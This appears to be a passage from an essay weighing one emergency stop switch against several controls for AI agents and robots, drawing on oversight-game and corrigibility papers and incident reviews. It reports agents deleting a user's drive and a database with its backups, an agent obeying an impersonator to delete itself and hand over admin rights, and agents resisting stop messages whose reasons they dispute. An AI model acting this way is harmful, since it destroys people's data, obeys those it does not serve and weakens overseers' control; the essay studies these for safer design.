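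Separate controls avoid the question, but people will sometimes choose the wrong control. If they do so 10% of the time with the same average loss, separate controls lose 0.44 points per press, compared with 1.44 for asking when c is 1. Choosing also takes time. Suppose that in 1% of protective overrides the person hesitates so long that the robot hits somebody, and count an injury as 1,000 points. That adds 0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 1 point to the average loss, which cancels the advantage.

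The designer can avoid most of this danger by making one large button halt the robot and offering the other choices only after the robot has stopped. The manager can then take her time deciding whether to redirect it or shut it down.

Even with separate controls, the robot can't determine what to learn from an override. If the manager redirects a box from aisle four to the dock, the robot receives the new destination but not her reason. She may have changed her mind or noticed a misread label, and she would have to indicate which separately.

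### Models that offer more than an off-switch

*The Oversight Game* models an AI that chooses at every step whether to act on its plan or ask, and a person who chooses whether to trust the AI or oversee it. If the AI asks and the person oversees, the person can substitute another action or switch the AI off. Otherwise, the AI's plan goes ahead.

The main theorem concerns an AI that stops asking in one particular situation and acts alone instead. Under the theorem's assumptions, if this change benefits the AI, it cannot harm the person. The proof splits the long-run value for each of them into two parts:

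- AI's value = shared part + a part that depends only on the person's policy
- Person's value = shared part + a part that depends only on the AI's policy

When the AI changes its own policy, only the shared part of its value can change, so the AI benefits only if that part rises. The person then benefits too, unless being asked less often lowers the other part of the person's value. The theorem assumes that the values split in this way and that being asked less often doesn't lower the other part. Both assumptions hold if the AI and the person have identical rewards, but then the result is trivial because anything that benefits one benefits the other.

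The paper proves that when both sides have identical rewards that penalise unsafe actions, questions and oversight, and some pair of policies avoids every unsafe action, there is a safe pair that needs the least oversight. Neither side can reduce that oversight alone while staying safe. The paper also proves that if each correction lowers the task's long-run value by at most ε, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ), or 5 points when ε is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. This bound covers a shutdown only when stopping is almost as good as continuing.

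The researchers also trained two language models to play the AI and the overseer in simulated tasks with email, payments and other tools. The AI learned to ask in 99.4% of risky situations and 3.9% of safe ones. But the researchers had built the risks into the rewards, and no real person took part. They also deliberately gave the overseer no way to override an AI that acts without asking, so a warehouse robot trained like this would still need a stop button.

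Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, uses the same choices but gives each side private information. In the main example, a warehouse robot plans to take an item quickly from a high shelf. The operator knows how much she values speed and safety, and only the robot can detect whether the shelf's bracket is damaged. The plan is worth 430 to her if the bracket is sound and −840 if it is damaged, and she thinks there is a 30% chance of damage. On average, she expects the plan to be worth

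0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49.

The robot finds that the bracket is damaged. If the operator treats a request for oversight as routine, she will rely on her average and let the robot continue. Asking costs 100 and would change nothing, so the robot doesn't ask, and the stack of goods is likely to fall. If she knows that the robot asks only when it has found damage, she can infer from its request that the plan is worth −840, and she stops the robot.

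Tong proves that with such an understanding, the robot should ask about a dangerous plan whenever the chance that the operator would object to it exceeds 100/840, or about 12%. This threshold doesn't depend on how likely she thought damage was beforehand. Without the understanding, she will intervene only if she already thought the chance of damage was above 34%. These results assume a single round, shared rewards, two possible types of plan and of operator, and an operator who can only approve the plan or stop it. Over repeated rounds, the operator may learn from accidents or from the robot's requests, but Tong leaves the best long-run policy as an open problem.

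A signal is more useful when it can mean only one thing. This also applies to signals people send, such as pressing the emergency stop.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the agent five objectives, ranked in this order: defer to the person, keep the off-switch usable, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do the task. The agent adds up its weighted scores on these objectives, with the weights far enough apart that success at the task cannot make up for breaking a higher priority. For example, suppose the task is worth between −10 and 10 points, and deference scores 1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval. If the weight on deference is 11, acting without approval loses 22 points compared with waiting and can gain at most 20 on the task.

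Nayebi proves that in a one-round off-switch game, an agent that maximises this total always waits for the person's decision, keeps the switch working, tells the truth and avoids irreversible effects. Unlike the robot in the original off-switch game, it waits even if it is certain of its plan or the person makes mistakes. The proof assumes that the task's value has a known limit and that the designer has defined all five objectives correctly. Nayebi needs Carey and Everitt's vigilance and caution conditions to show that the person also benefits.

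This agent asks for approval before every action, whereas the AI in *The Oversight Game* learns to ask selectively. Asking every time could be a serious drawback, since many developers already approve agents' actions without close review. The person can only approve an action or switch the agent off, so redirecting it or reversing its work would require other controls.

For longer tasks, Nayebi bounds the chance of a violation when the agent has learned its objectives imperfectly, but only under very restrictive conditions. The agent's safety margin for irreversible effects is smaller than the weight on that objective, yet it must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times a total that is more than four times that weight. This is possible only if γ is below 1/9, so the agent must hardly value anything beyond its next step. The bound grows more than ninefold with each additional step, so even a small learning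 error soon makes it useless.

Nayebi also proves that no program can determine, for every agent an attacker has altered, whether the agent will ever violate these priorities, though checking a limited number of steps is feasible. A designer who uses ranked objectives should therefore still provide a halt that works without the agent's cooperation.

In all three models, the person the AI serves or the person who supervises it can stop it, but a bystander cannot.

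### The case for a single switch

A single switch is faster to use. A robot moving at 2 metres per second travels another metre while somebody spends half a second choosing a button. A frightened person is also less likely to press the wrong button if there is only one.

Even one clearly marked button can go unused. Perez describes how a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before an employee pressed the stop button, and he died ten days later. More buttons would probably not have made those riders act sooner. Supporters of several controls can accept this, as long as the other controls do not delay the halt.

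A single switch also avoids giving an agent a reason it could dispute. Tests show that agents' compliance varies with the reason in a stop message, so a system that evaluates reasons before stopping may fail to stop when it rejects them. Perez points out that a language model's output has effects only through the software that runs it. People can therefore halt an agent by revoking its passwords or cutting its connection, whatever the model produces. Supporters of several controls can reply that people can still give their reasons after such a halt.

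A single switch is also simpler to test. Using the earlier estimate of about 770 trials for each reason, a designer could test one switch with all four reasons in 3,080 trials. Testing each of four controls with each reason would take 12,320. The need to test what happens after the single switch halts the robot reduces this difference. If the manager then redirects the robot by typing an instruction, the designer must also test typed instructions, which vary far more than button presses.

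### The case for several controls

A switch that can only turn everything off may do far more than the situation requires. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. According to Perez, the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It restored access in stages, finishing on July 1, after training a filter to block a known way around the models' safeguards.

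In their review of 695 agent incidents, Wang and colleagues found that users often had no option between letting an agent continue and disabling it. For example, when Figma's design tool kept copying Apple's weather app, the company switched the whole feature off because it had no narrower remedy. Wang and colleagues counted 81 incidents in which people could not easily pause, redirect or limit the agent, and 42 in which an attempt to stop it or transfer control failed. An incident could count in more than one category. The figures cover publicly reported cases, so they do not show how common these problems are.

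People may also put off using a switch that destroys useful work. Suppose the manager suspects that the robot is about to cause a loss of 50 points. A shutdown that loses 10 points is worth using only if she thinks the chance of the 50-point loss is above 20%, while a pause that loses 1 point is worth using at anything above 2%. The pause therefore lets her check a small suspicion before a serious problem develops. A supporter of the single switch could reply that the switch should pause the robot and preserve its work, which is a good answer when the robot can safely wait.

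To make an action reversible, designers have to preserve what a reversal will need, for instance by keeping backups where the agent cannot delete them. Wang and colleagues counted 42 incidents in which people could not undo the harm or obtain a proper remedy. In one, Google's Antigravity agent deleted everything on a user's drive with a command that bypassed the recycle bin. An undo button would not have helped because the agent had left nothing to restore.

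Some harm also happens too fast for any stop button to prevent. A coding agent at the company PocketOS deleted the main database and all its backups in about nine seconds. Limits on what the agent could delete would have helped more than another way to stop it.

A single switch may not stop the whole system. An AI agent can use several companies' services at once, and Perez argues that the developer, the business using the agent and the infrastructure provider may each be able to stop only part of the system. Perez compares this to a railway, where a passenger's alarm must reach the driver, and controllers must account for other trains on the line. A designer could still give the user one button, but it would have to send coordinated orders to every part of the system.

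Having several controls creates its own risks, especially if the agent doesn't check who is using them. In a case Perez cites, a stranger changed his display name to match an agent owner's. The agent followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and transfer its administrative privileges to him. If he had only been able to halt it, the owner could have restarted it with its files intact.

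Current expert guidance favours several controls. Interruptibility is one of the principles for managing AI agents that came out of a meeting of scientists, AI companies and government institutes in Singapore in May 2026. Under this principle, operators should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent should be unable to tamper with these controls. Developers should build the shutdown mechanism outside the agent's reasoning, and whoever controls the environment it runs in should be able to reverse its effects. The principle allows a single emergency button as long as operators also have the other controls.

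### What measurements could settle

Both sides make claims about how people behave under pressure, and researchers could test these. They could have volunteers supervise a simulated robot with one button, four buttons, or one button followed by a menu. Without warning, the robot would misread a label, block an exit, receive a changed order or approach a visitor. The researchers could measure how long people take to halt it, how often they choose the wrong control, and how long they put up with a problem before acting. To estimate c, they could measure how much time people lose by answering the robot's questions.

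Designers also need better records of why people press stop. In the warehouse example, if protective overrides made up 20% of presses and agent errors 40%, the average loss from assuming an error would rise from 4.4 to 6.4. Designers should record how often the robot misreads each kind of answer too, because a bystander shouting across a noisy warehouse may be harder to understand than a manager at a keyboard. If the robot misread half the answers about protection and none of the others, the average loss from misreading would be 1.0 instead of 0.44.

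Incident records could show whether adding controls should be the priority. Perez used two language models to classify reports of AI harm and found no stop in about 80% of 1,213 incidents. Where a stop had been possible, physical incidents and those involving agents mostly lacked the technical means, while informational, economic and social harms mostly lacked someone with the authority to order one. Better controls could help where the technical means were missing, but they would do little where nobody had the authority to use them.

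A designer cannot measure how much of the manager's time a stranger's safety is worth. Setting the loss for ignoring a protective override at 20 points is partly a moral judgement, and so is deciding who may order the robot to resume. The designer can state these judgements and check whether reasonable changes to them would favour a different design.
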